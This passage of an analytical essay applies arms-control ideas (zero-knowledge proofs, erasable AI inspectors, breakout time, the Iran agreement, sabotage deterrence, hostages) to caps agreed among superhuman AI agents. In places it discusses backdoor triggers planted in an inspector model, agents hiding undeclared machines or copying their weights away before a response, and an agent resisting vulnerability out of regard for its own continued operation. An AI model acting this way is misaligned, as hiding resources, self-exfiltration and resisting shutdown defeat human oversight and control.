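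A game with marbles shows how this can work. A has two cups holding equal numbers of marbles and wants to convince B of this without revealing the number. Out of B's sight, A puts marbles in two buckets, just enough to bring each to 100 once a cup is added. B chooses which cup goes into which bucket. If both buckets then hold 100, B has evidence that the cups match and no clue to how many marbles they held. If the cups differed, A could have filled each bucket to match a particular cup, but half the time B would choose the other arrangement and the totals would be wrong. Over five rounds, A would avoid detection about 3 per cent of the time.

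For warheads, a beam of neutrons replaces the marbles:

1. The inspector designates a reference warhead, for example one taken from a deployed missile.
2. The host measures in private how many neutrons pass through such a warhead to each point behind it. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them.
3. Still in private, the host gives fresh detectors a starting dose of bubbles. Where the warhead blocks many neutrons, the dose is high, so that each detector should end at the same agreed total.
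4. The inspector decides at random which prepared detectors go behind the reference warhead and which go behind the items under test.
5. The host turns on the beam, and both sides count the bubbles. If the items match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random scatter.

The scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. These counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. The final count therefore scatters exactly as it would with no warhead in the beam.

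Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel, with a target of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. They could confirm that an item was identical to the reference without learning its layout, and could distinguish significantly altered items from the reference. They also worked out that a cheating host's best strategy with *n* items is to present *n* − 1 fakes and detectors prepared to match them. The inspector's random choice then matches all the items and detectors with probability 1/*n*. If a mismatched test still passes with probability *β*, the host escapes detection with probability 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*), which is 19 per cent when *n* is 10 and *β* is 0.1. Three independent rounds would cut this to under 1 per cent.

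In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories review the proposal. Their main objection is that the test shows only that the items are the same. If the reference is not a real warhead, every item could be an empty container and pass, so inspectors need some other reason to trust the reference and must guard it between visits. Errors could also reveal information about the host's warhead. A slight misalignment leaves the warhead's edges visible in the counts, and if the beam never came on, the detectors would show the starting dose, which is a negative image of the weapon. Each measurement could take up to several hours, so inspectors could not repeat it as freely as a computer repeats a cryptographic test.

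Better measurement methods can narrow some of these gaps. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a method that responds to the isotopes in an object as well as its shape, which makes a convincing fake harder to build. Inspectors would still need a trusted reference to compare the object against.

### Proofs about computations

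An AI agent's secrets are mostly data, so it could use cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs directly. Marleau and colleagues note that zero-knowledge methods can confirm the output of a single logic gate, and therefore of any computation, since digital circuits are built from such gates. The agent would first publish a fingerprint of its program and records, committing itself to both. It would then translate the computation into a long list of equations that hold only if every step was correct. The inspector would send random challenges that a false list would almost certainly fail, and the agent's answers would reveal nothing about the hidden values.

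Agents that cooperate on the basis of proof could use this. Checking a mathematical proof is a computation, so A could show B that its committed program has a valid proof of compliance with the cap, without revealing the program. In principle, this answers Hotz's objection to handing over source code.

Proving a computation without revealing the secret data behind it takes far longer than doing the computation. Marleau and colleagues (2015) estimated that proving knowledge of a message with a given fingerprint could take hours or days. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. An H100 can do the underlying calculation in well under a second, so the proof took at least a thousand times as long. An agent under a cap on computing could therefore not prove everything it did.

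A could prove a sample of its work. Suppose it uses half its computing allowance on proofs that take a thousand times as much computing as the work itself. It can then prove one piece of its work in every thousand. If A commits to all its work before B picks the sample, B would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 3,000 forbidden pieces. A breach that needs only ten pieces would almost always go undetected.

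### Inspectors that forget

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state complies. States worry that such a monitor might favour one side or that the other side has infiltrated it, as happened in Iraq. Two AI agents could use an AI inspector and erase it after it reports, so that it could not later reveal what it saw, as a human inspector could.

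The parties would agree on a model to act as inspector and on its instructions, then install it on a sealed machine with no outside connection. The party being inspected would load its code and records, and the inspector would read them and question that party about anything odd. The inspector would then give one answer from a fixed list, such as "complies" or "does not comply", and the parties would erase or physically destroy the machine.

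Recent proposals contain most of these parts, but they are designed for commercial secrets, not treaties. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) suggests using a capable model as the trusted third party, with no memory between tasks and strict limits on its output. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) considers inventors who must reveal an idea to sell it, and has AI agents inside protected hardware examine the idea and settle the payment. In the paper's model, full disclosure is safe only if the idea is worth less than the hardware can protect. An AI agent's own weights may be worth more than any hardware can protect.

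A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but ten answers can identify one site in a thousand. Even one answer can matter a great deal if it reveals whether A would accept 41 per cent. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

The harder problem is the inspector's competence. A can prepare its records to mislead the inspecting model, and if B helped train the model, B may have hidden a trigger in it that produces the answer B wants. An inspector less capable than A might miss a disguised violation, while one more capable than both could be dangerous to run, although the sealed machine would reduce that risk.

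### Disclosure on condition

Sometimes a party wants to reveal a secret but fears how the other side will use it. Rivals who both overestimate their chances in a war could correct the error by showing each other their forces, but this would also show where those forces are weakest.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents whose programs can make disclosure depend on the other agent's program. For example, A's program reveals A's strength only if B's program will reveal B's in return and use the information only to set the agreed split. If B's program would attack on learning A's weak points, A's program reveals nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach outcomes as efficient as if neither had started with any private information, without a mediator.

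The result extends program equilibrium to private information and has the same weakness. A has to know that the program it reads is the only one that will ever receive the secret. If B's owner keeps a copy of the secret, A must rely on B to keep its promise about how the secret is used. An inspector that erases what it learns would help, since the two programs could exchange secrets on a sealed machine and release only the split.

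### Committed data and the real world

Suppose A commits to its machines' logs and proves in zero knowledge that their total computing stays under the cap. The proof can be valid even if ten machines are missing from the logs or A's software falsified the entries. Cryptography can show that a statement follows from the committed data, but it takes a physical check to show that the data are true. Marleau and colleagues' empty containers are a physical example of the same problem.

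If trusted chip factories published a fingerprint of every serial number delivered to A, A could prove that its committed list accounts for all of them without revealing where any chip is. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips are at the listed sites, but A could open only the entries they chose at random. Visiting 13 of 100 sites would reveal only those 13 locations, but with a fresh sample each year, inspectors would know about half the sites after five years unless A moved its machines.

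None of this helps B find what A never declared. Chips from an unknown factory appear on no list, so B would have to search A's territory for them. A search reveals far more than a sealed inspector's answer. An agent could limit what a search exposes by moving its secrets away from the places most likely to arouse suspicion, which Saddam Hussein could not do with his palaces.

States have often ruled out inspections that would have proved compliance because those inspections would also have exposed secrets. AI agents start from a worse position because their machines contain their minds, but they have remedies that governments lack, including inspectors they can erase and proofs about programs they never reveal. These remedies could greatly reduce the problem for declared code and machines, provided both agents trust the sealed hardware and the physical records. The problem remains almost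 unchanged for undeclared holdings.

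## Breakout time and the speed of response

An inspection that finds a violation protects nobody if the other parties learn of it too late to respond. Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation to the point where it gives the cheater a decisive advantage. A cap can hold only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Suppose a cheater needs three weeks to break out, inspectors visit every seven days, and the parties take ten days to agree on what the inspectors found. In the worst case, the cheating begins just after a visit, which leaves four days to respond. If cutting the cheater's power lines takes five days, the cheater breaks out a day before the power is cut, even though the inspectors made no mistake.

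### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé studied the last two terms of this sum before most arms control treaties existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, he examined why the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He followed it with "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé warned that a violator that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction.

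Iklé expected trouble mainly at the decision stage. The injured country might not want to endanger policies it cared about more, world opinion would soon forget, and the violator could exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. Roberts adds that cheating that threatens only some parties may not produce a coalition willing to punish it, a problem that grew as treaties took in more countries. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

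Iklé also distinguished responses that only restore the military balance from those that leave the violator worse off. He summed up a cheater's view of a restorative response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the deterrence model used earlier, such a response sets the penalty *F* to zero, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, *G*/(*G* + *F*), rises to 100 per cent.

His main example was a proposed ban on nuclear tests. One forbidden test would not have decided a war, so a response that took a year could still have been useful. A fast response matters much more when a violation can become decisive within weeks.

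### Deadlines for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors plan around a similar calculation. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the significant quantity for one bomb at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, rising to 75 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is enriched to less than 20 per cent. The glossary also estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The last column below shows how quickly the agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion.

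| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes on substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. They leave out transport and final assembly.

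*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. That leaves no time to decide or act, and for metal the detection goal is three or four times as long as the conversion. A state as well prepared as the IAEA's glossary assumes could therefore have the parts of a bomb before anyone noticed the missing material. But few states are so well prepared, and one bomb does not give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, so there is usually more time to respond than this suggests.

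### The Iran agreement

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six powers concluded in 2015, used breakout time as a design target. American officials estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and wanted to lengthen this to at least a year. Iran agreed to limit its centrifuges and its uranium stock, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, in return for relief from sanctions. A year would have given the other parties time to confirm a breach, argue about it and respond.

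The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran kept to the limits at first but began exceeding them in 2019. By June 2025 it had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025). That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

Detection was the fastest part of the response. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The decision to respond took six years, although the parties had agreed on a response in advance. This response, called snapback, let a party restore the old UN sanctions without facing a veto, but a party still had to choose to start it. The Security Council could stop it only by passing a resolution to keep the sanctions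 lifted, and in September 2025 just four members voted for one. The sanctions returned 30 days after Britain, France and Germany asked for them.

Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they ended most inspections. On 18 October 2025, Iran declared the agreement's restrictions terminated (Iran Daily, *Iran announces JCPOA termination; blasts UN resolutions revival*, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026. That September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The next day, Russia and China opposed an attempt to revive the council's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN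 Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. It had also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA could not confirm where the enriched uranium was or rule out that Iran had diverted it. Four Western governments complained that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

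The bombing probably lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich new uranium, but it also lengthened the time outsiders would need to notice. Nobody outside Iran can say which effect is larger. The case also shows a limit of the timing condition. The agreement began to fail when the United States openly withdrew while Iran was complying, and faster detection would not have helped.

### How fast a cheater could grow

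Uranium stocks grow at a rate set by the number of centrifuges, so negotiators could lengthen breakout time by removing some of them. AI agents could use machines to build more machines, and their holdings would then grow exponentially. If a cheater's resources double every *D*, and it needs *k* times the cap for a decisive advantage, its breakout time is *D* × log₂ *k*. With *k* = 8, it needs three doublings.

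With a hidden reserve, the cheater needs fewer of those doublings once the violation becomes visible. If the reserve is *h* times the cap, the cheater starts at (1 + *h*) times the cap, and its breakout time falls to *D* × log₂(*k*/(1 + *h*)).

| Hidden reserve | Doublings needed | Breakout if *D* is 4 months | Breakout if *D* is 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 months | 3 weeks |
| As large as the cap | 2 | 8 months | 2 weeks |
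| Three times the cap | 1 | 4 months | 1 week |
| Seven times the cap | 0 | None | None |

An error in *k* matters less than an error in *D*. If the cheater needs 16 times the cap instead of 8, it has to double four times instead of three, which lengthens breakout by a third. If *D* is four times as long as expected, breakout takes four times as long.

Exponential growth also weakens Iklé's restorative response. If the other party notices the violation after a month and starts growing at the same rate, it never catches up, because the ratio between them stays what it was when the responder began. The cheater stays about 19 per cent larger if the doubling time is four months, and nearly 20 times as large if it is a week. When rivals grow quickly, the responder therefore has to stop the cheater's growth, because matching it does not restore the balance.

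Nobody has measured *D* for superhuman agents, but software trends give a rough starting point. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite amounts to a doubling every seven and a half months. AI systems that did all the research themselves might go faster. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. They write that even a tenfold overall speedup could fit a decade of AI development into a year. Applied to the threefold trend, that speedup would mean a doubling every 23 days and three doublings in about ten weeks.

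The tenfold figure is illustrative and isn't based on measurement. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a cap on computing would limit both the experiments and the number of copies. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that an intelligence explosion depends on gains not leveling off quickly. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) expects progress to come in rapid spurts rather than smoothly. If he is right, an average doubling time could be falsely reassuring. A single discovery as large as the transformer, with its estimated 7.2-fold gain, would provide almost all of the three doublings at once.

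There is even less evidence for industry, because no factory today can copy itself. Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram gives a rough idea of the power required. A factory that copies itself in four months would need about 10 watts per kilogram of its own mass, and one that copies itself in a week would need about 165. Mining, transport and assembly might slow copying much further. The two doubling times in the table are therefore assumptions for working out a treaty's margins, and the parties would have to revise them as they learned more.

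### What a responder can speed up

All three terms on the responder's side could shrink. Sensors and resident inspectors can watch a declared site continuously, so detection does not have to wait for the next visit. An AI agent could assess an alarm in seconds, while a government might need weeks of meetings. Agents could also agree on responses in advance, as the parties did with snapback, and write them into programs that every party can read. That would remove the weakness of snapback, which sat unused for years because no party chose to start it.

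Several agents may still take time to reach a decision together. An agent that a breach doesn't threaten has little reason to hurry, as Roberts found with states, and it might dispute the evidence to avoid having to act. A rule that specifies the required evidence and the response before anyone knows who will cheat would make such delays and disputes less likely.

The remaining delays come from moving and building things. A signal can cross the Earth in about a tenth of a second, but a ship travelling at 20 knots needs 11 days to cover 10,000 kilometres. If the cheater doubles every week, that voyage takes more than half of a three-week breakout. A responder that has to build a chip factory first will almost certainly be too late.

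Distance in space slows both detection and response. Light takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on the planets' positions, and a conventional spacecraft takes about seven months. A cheater on Mars that doubled in size every week could in principle double 30 times before the spacecraft arrived, although it would run out of accessible materials first. An agreement that covered several planets would need the means to respond on each of them.

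### Breaches in software and breaches in factories

A breach in a data centre can begin and finish without anything leaving the building. An agent might run forbidden research on its declared machines, or use them to attack a rival's. If a simple trusted chip controls the power supply, as in the design discussed earlier, the response can be as quick as the breach. But the damage may be impossible to reverse. An agent that has found a better algorithm will not lose it when the power goes off. It could also send a copy of itself elsewhere. A trillion weights occupy about 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 27 minutes, so a response that took an hour would be too late to stop the copy.

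Breakout and response are both slower with factories. Suppose a cheater starts with 1,000 tonnes of machinery and doubles it every week. Its factories would draw 165 megawatts in the first week, as calculated earlier, then 330 in the second and 660 in the third. Rivals looking for heat would have a good chance of noticing in the first week. That would leave them two weeks to stop it, enough time for a missile or a nearby robot to arrive but perhaps not a ship.

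A breach is most dangerous when it starts in software and the others can respond only by physical means. A hidden data centre is the obvious example. Its owner never installed the chip that would let inspectors turn it off remotely, so someone has to find the building and reach it. To decide most conflicts, a software lead still has to become control over machines and territory. This gives the others some time, unless the cheater first uses its lead to take over existing machines.

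### Automatic responses and false alarms

Faster responses leave less time to check whether an alarm is real. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the blog Isegoria reprints, Thomas Schelling writes that a nuclear system able to react within fifteen minutes may deter strongly, but it "poses an awful choice" when the warning is uncertain. He also gives the example of the mobilisation of 1914, which was hard to stop once it had begun. Armies that could wait would have had more time to find out what their rivals intended.

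Repeated checks make false alarms much rarer, as calculated earlier, but each check uses up part of the breakout time. If breakout takes 21 days, the response takes 5 days and each independent check takes 4 days, the parties have time for three checks and a response before breakout. If breakout takes 7 days, they don't have time for even one check, and must choose between acting on a first alarm and accepting that some cheaters will get away.

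A responder should be surer of a breakout before choosing a response that would do more harm if mistaken. Let *c* be the harm from punishing an honest party and *M* the harm from missing a real breakout. Acting is better when the probability of a real breakout exceeds *c*/(*c* + *M*). Suppose *M* is 1,000. If the response is to bomb the suspect's data centres, with *c* at 500, the responder should be at least a third sure. If the response is to pause the suspect's computing for an hour, with *c* at 1, a probability of 0.1 per cent is enough.

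Agents could therefore automate the minor, reversible steps and require more evidence before any destructive one. A first alarm might freeze the suspect's construction sites, and a second might cut its computing in half. Force would be allowed only after inspectors with several different designs confirmed the violation. Even a short pause would have to apply to everyone, including the party that raised the alarm, because otherwise a party could forge an alarm and attack while its rival was switched off.

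Two automatic systems can also trigger each other. If A's system responds to a false alarm by attacking B's machines, B's system detects a real attack and responds too, and both may finish before either owner has examined the original evidence. Agents could test their response programs against each other beforehand, which governments have rarely been able to do. Such tests would reveal loops between the two programs, but not how the programs behave when the sensors fail in a way nobody anticipated.

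### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter a bid for dominance in AI by threatening to disable it before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the cold war standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack first. They argue that it already describes the relationship between the United States and China and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. The threats would escalate in steps:

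1. spying on a rival's project;
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training of a model or making its chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities.

The argument depends on sabotage being easier than protection. Above-ground data centres currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and push costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. For the timing condition, this means the time available to respond starts well before breakout, because rivals can act while the project is still under way. Sabotage would also do more than restore the balance, since the cheater would lose its investment.

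Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states place data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also want rivals to make the steps of escalation clear to each other. The threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and AI inspectors could report whether a site was complying without revealing anything else.

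Arnold objects that rivals may not see a breakout in time. Counting chips and data centres misses advances in algorithms, and he points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it had cost far less than its American rivals. Many separate laboratories would be hard to watch at once, and the spying that the scheme requires could itself provoke a crisis. A state might also see chips bought for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that a rival is preparing to race ahead, and if its sabotage plans start automatically, that mistake would lead directly to an attack.

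Arnold adds that fear of being attacked could make each side attack first. If A's project looks close to success, and A thinks B will sabotage any such project, A has a reason to strike B's means of sabotage. He still considers the framework a useful starting point, and thinks better measures of progress and clear thresholds for action could repair it.

The objection seems stronger for superhuman agents than for states. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is easy against large sites in known locations, but agents could eventually do much of their work in small or hidden ones. An agent would also have to keep itself vulnerable for the threat to work. The archive-keeper could tolerate that if it kept the archive away from its main machines, so that rivals could disable its computing without touching the archive. An agent that values its own continued operation might find a standing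 threat to its machines harder to accept than a cap.

### Caps, growth and reserves

Lowering the cap lengthens breakout time only if a cheater needs a fixed amount of resources to win. The table compares a cheater that needs 800 units, whatever its rivals have, with one that needs eight times the cap because its rivals are also at the cap. Each cheater is assumed to hold 10 hidden units.

| Cap | Doublings to reach 800 units | Doublings to reach eight times the cap |
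|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | None: it is already there |

A fixed requirement might apply to a project such as building one weapon that no defence can stop. A relative requirement fits a contest of strength, where lower caps make hidden stocks more important. Parties that can't tell which kind of requirement they face should be wary of very low caps.

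Limiting growth affects *D*. A yearly limit on permitted growth does not slow a party that ignores it, but it makes fast growth suspicious, so inspectors need less evidence to raise an alarm. Limits on factories do slow a cheater. If a party's factories can add only 5 per cent of the cap each month and can't make more factories, a party at the cap needs 140 months to reach eight times the cap. To grow faster, it would first have to build new factories, which takes time and gives off heat. Agents could therefore ban general-purpose factories that can reproduce themselves, though such factories would be hard to classify, as earlier sections showed.

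When machines multiply quickly, slowing their growth lengthens breakout time more than lowering caps does. If *D* rises from one week to four, the breakout time at *k* = 8 rises from 3 weeks to 12. With *D* at one week, breakout would take 12 weeks only if a cheater needed 4,096 times the cap.

Reserves held for responding shorten the response, because responders do not have to build what they already have. They also raise the amount a cheater must reach. If the others hold a reserve as large as their combined cap, a cheater in a contest of relative strength needs one more doubling. Schelling noted that forces designed to survive an attack can partly substitute for warning time, and so would a reserve that the cheater could not destroy early. But a reserve's holder could also use it to cheat, which is why New START limited launchers held out of service. Agents could divide the reserve among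 several sites and require more than one party's consent to release it, though this would slow the decision.

A reserve of repair equipment and defences would frighten rivals less than a reserve of weapons, but it might not stop a cheater's growth. The parties would probably need some means of disabling a site, kept close enough to use within days. Ensuring that nobody misuses it over decades is a question of enforcement.

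For states, the slowest part of the response has usually been deciding what to do. Inspectors knew about Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium for years before the other parties agreed on a response. AI agents could greatly reduce that delay by settling their responses in advance, but their violations could also move much faster, and their intelligence would not shorten travel times or guarantee that they notice a hidden site. The problem would shift from finding the political will to respond to having the means already in place and a reliable reason to use them.

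## Enforcement when no one stands above the parties

Even if inspectors catch a violation in time and every party accepts the evidence, the violator still has its extra machines. In a dispute between two companies, a court can order the loser to pay and send officers to collect. No such court stands above governments, and none would stand above superhuman agents unless they built it themselves. Without one, each party will punish a breach only if doing so serves its own goals when the breach happens.

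### How governments have answered violations

The INF Treaty of 1987 led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*, 2019). The United States first concluded in 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729 (Congressional Research Service, 2019). In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The deadline passed, both countries suspended their obligations, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*).

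The ultimatum came more than four years after the finding. In the interim, the Pentagon studied its military options and in 2017 began research that the treaty allowed, according to the Department of Defense (2019). In its withdrawal statement, reprinted in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), the United States dated the Russian programme to the mid-2000s or earlier and claimed that Russia had by then fielded the missile. Moscow never accepted the charge. The Pioneer's *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States* (2019) quotes the ministry's complaint that Washington had relied on deliberately misleading information.

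Withdrawing from the INF Treaty was an odd punishment, because it freed Russia from the limit it was accused of breaking. Kimball (2019), in *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director*, called for a strong response but pointed out that ending the treaty would not eliminate a single 9M729 missile. The United States also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to Russia, because China was never bound by the treaty and had built missiles in the same range.

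Governments have also put up with violations. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) lists several by the Soviet Union, including a new missile and encrypted test data that broke the SALT II agreement, and a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Many Americans wanted to withdraw, but neither agreement collapsed over these violations. The two countries went on to negotiate the INF Treaty, and the Soviet Union addressed the violations only in 1989. Egel and Vaynman argue that a damaged agreement can still be useful. The United States had doubted Russian compliance with the Open Skies Treaty since at least 2010, but observation flights under the treaty gave it critical information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014.

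The parties could wait because none of these violations threatened to decide a war within weeks. An agent whose rival could break out in three weeks could not spend four years studying its options.

### A fair deal that stops being fair

A deal can also fail without cheating if one side grows stronger and demands new terms. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when such a shift leads to war.

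Suppose A and B share a pot worth 1 each year for ten years, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. This year the odds are even, so each expects 0.4 a year from fighting, or 4 over the ten years. An equal split would give each of them 5. But B is growing stronger, and from next year it would win a war 90 per cent of the time. It could then expect 0.72 a year from fighting, which is more than the half it had promised to accept, so A knows that B will reopen the terms.

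B can offer A the whole pot this year to prevent an attack, but from next year A can count on no more than 0.28 a year, because B will not settle for less than 0.72. A's best possible deal is therefore worth 1 + (9 × 0.28) = 3.52, while attacking now is worth 4. A attacks, although both would have done better with the equal split. To prevent this, B would have had to promise A a larger share in later years, and it would have had no reason to keep that promise.

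This year's pot is too small to make up for nine bad years. In Powell's model, which has no final year, very patient parties fight when the change in the odds exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share that war destroys. Here the threshold is 25 percentage points, and B's odds rise by 40. Changes could be larger among superhuman agents, since a single software discovery might multiply what one of them can do with the same chips.

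Powell describes another way war can start, even if the odds stay the same. Deterring an attack requires spending every year, while a war might remove the threat for good. If A spends more than 0.1 a year guarding its half of the pot, it keeps less than the 0.4 it expects from fighting. For the same reason, a cap that needs expensive monitoring forever could fail even if both agents comply with it.

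Better information removes part of the problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that arms programmes take years to produce weapons, so a stronger side that can see the investment can deter it by threatening to strike before the weapons arrive. This would apply to an agent's new chip factory, but not to an algorithm that an agent discovers on its declared machines, because its rivals would have no such warning.

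Even a settlement that both sides prefer to war can fail without enforcement. Wei Dai, who proposed secure joint construction, gives the example of a country A that would conquer country B with probability 0.9 in a war costing each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten faces. But if A loses the roll, it can go to war anyway. This raises B's chance of being conquered to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99, so B is better off refusing to roll. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it controlled B.

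### Retaliation and withdrawal

The simplest way to enforce an agreement is for each agent to threaten to stop complying if the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose the agents play many rounds and value each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before. An agent that always caps gets 3 a round. One that builds gets 4 a round until its rival responds, and 1 a round from then on. If the response takes *n* rounds, capping is at least as good as building when *δⁿ* is at least one third. When *δ* is 0.9, the threat works only if the rival responds within ten rounds.

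The parties need to be able to verify a breach before they punish it, and a return to compliance before they end the punishment. The United States and Russia never agreed on whether either had breached the INF Treaty.

Retaliation fails if the cheater wins outright before the response, because there are then no later rounds to punish it in. It also fails if the punisher would rather forgive. After a breach, both sides would gain by going back to payoffs of 3 each, and a cheater that expects this has little to fear. An agent could address this by running a program that its rivals can read and that never forgives, but a false alarm would then end the deal for good.

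### Hostages and escrow

A party can give itself more to lose from cheating by giving up control of something valuable until the agreement ends. In the deterrence model, this deposit adds to *F*, the loss from getting caught. When successful cheating was worth 1,000 and *F* was 90, inspectors had to catch violations about 92 per cent of the time. A deposit worth 910 would lower that to 50 per cent.

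The other parties have to verify that the deposit is real and that its owner can't do without it. Chips, fuel and land can work as deposits, but information does not, because the owner may have a copy. An agent that hands over its own weights has given up nothing if it still runs elsewhere. The archive-keeper values its archive most, but the archive would not work as a deposit if the agent had hidden a duplicate.

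Whoever holds a party's deposit is tempted to keep it by inventing a violation. The parties could put both deposits in a vault that opens only with both their keys, so that neither could take anything alone. If one party then violated the agreement, both would lose the use of their deposits. No deposit deters an agent that expects to win everything, because it would recover the deposit by winning.

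### Parts from the other side

Two agents could also arrange their industries so that neither can grow without the other. Agent A might make all the memory chips and agent B all the processors. If B cheats, A stops deliveries.

This mechanism has an advantage over most inspections because A doesn't have to visit B's machines. A knows how many memory chips it has delivered, so it can calculate the most machines B could have built. A cheater that needs eight times the cap for a decisive advantage would have to stockpile enough memory for the extra seven before breaking the agreement, and its supplier would notice the orders.

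The parties must verify that neither side can make the other's part or find a substitute. This is hard to check because a design file and a small workshop could be enough to do either. Superhuman agents would be good at finding substitutes, and the first to succeed would have a strong incentive to hide it by continuing to order the part. Dependence also lets each supplier extort its partner by threatening to stop deliveries, even if the partner has kept every promise.

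The fictional scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a version of this arrangement. Two AI systems, one American and one Chinese, each fear that the other will cooperate only until it can seize power alone. They combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation and share its work. The arrangement holds because neither can win without the other, but they need something stronger when the balance of power becomes unstable.

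### A trusted third party

Egel and Vaynman suggest having a body such as the IAEA do the monitoring, provided all sides believe it can detect violations and keep their secrets. An enforcer also needs the power to act, and the IAEA has none of its own. It reports to governments, and when its board referred Iran to the Security Council, Russia and China resisted the next step.

If A and B each have 100 units of strength, a third agent enforcing their agreement might need 200 to reliably defeat either one, and it could then rob both. The parties would have to verify the enforcer's goals as well as its competence, and keep verifying them if it could alter itself.

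A group of equals can enforce an agreement without a stronger member. If ten agents each hold a tenth of all resources, nine can punish one. But the nine must act together, and nothing stops six of the ten from accusing the other four and dividing up their property. The method also fails when mergers or conquests leave only two agents.

### Giving up the option to cheat

An agent that can rewrite itself might remove its own ability or wish to break the cap. In the pot example, B would change itself this year so that it won't attack next year, whatever the odds. A could then accept the equal split. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considers a group whose members all rewrite themselves to pursue the same combination of their goals. He thinks this would work as well as a merger if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce it.

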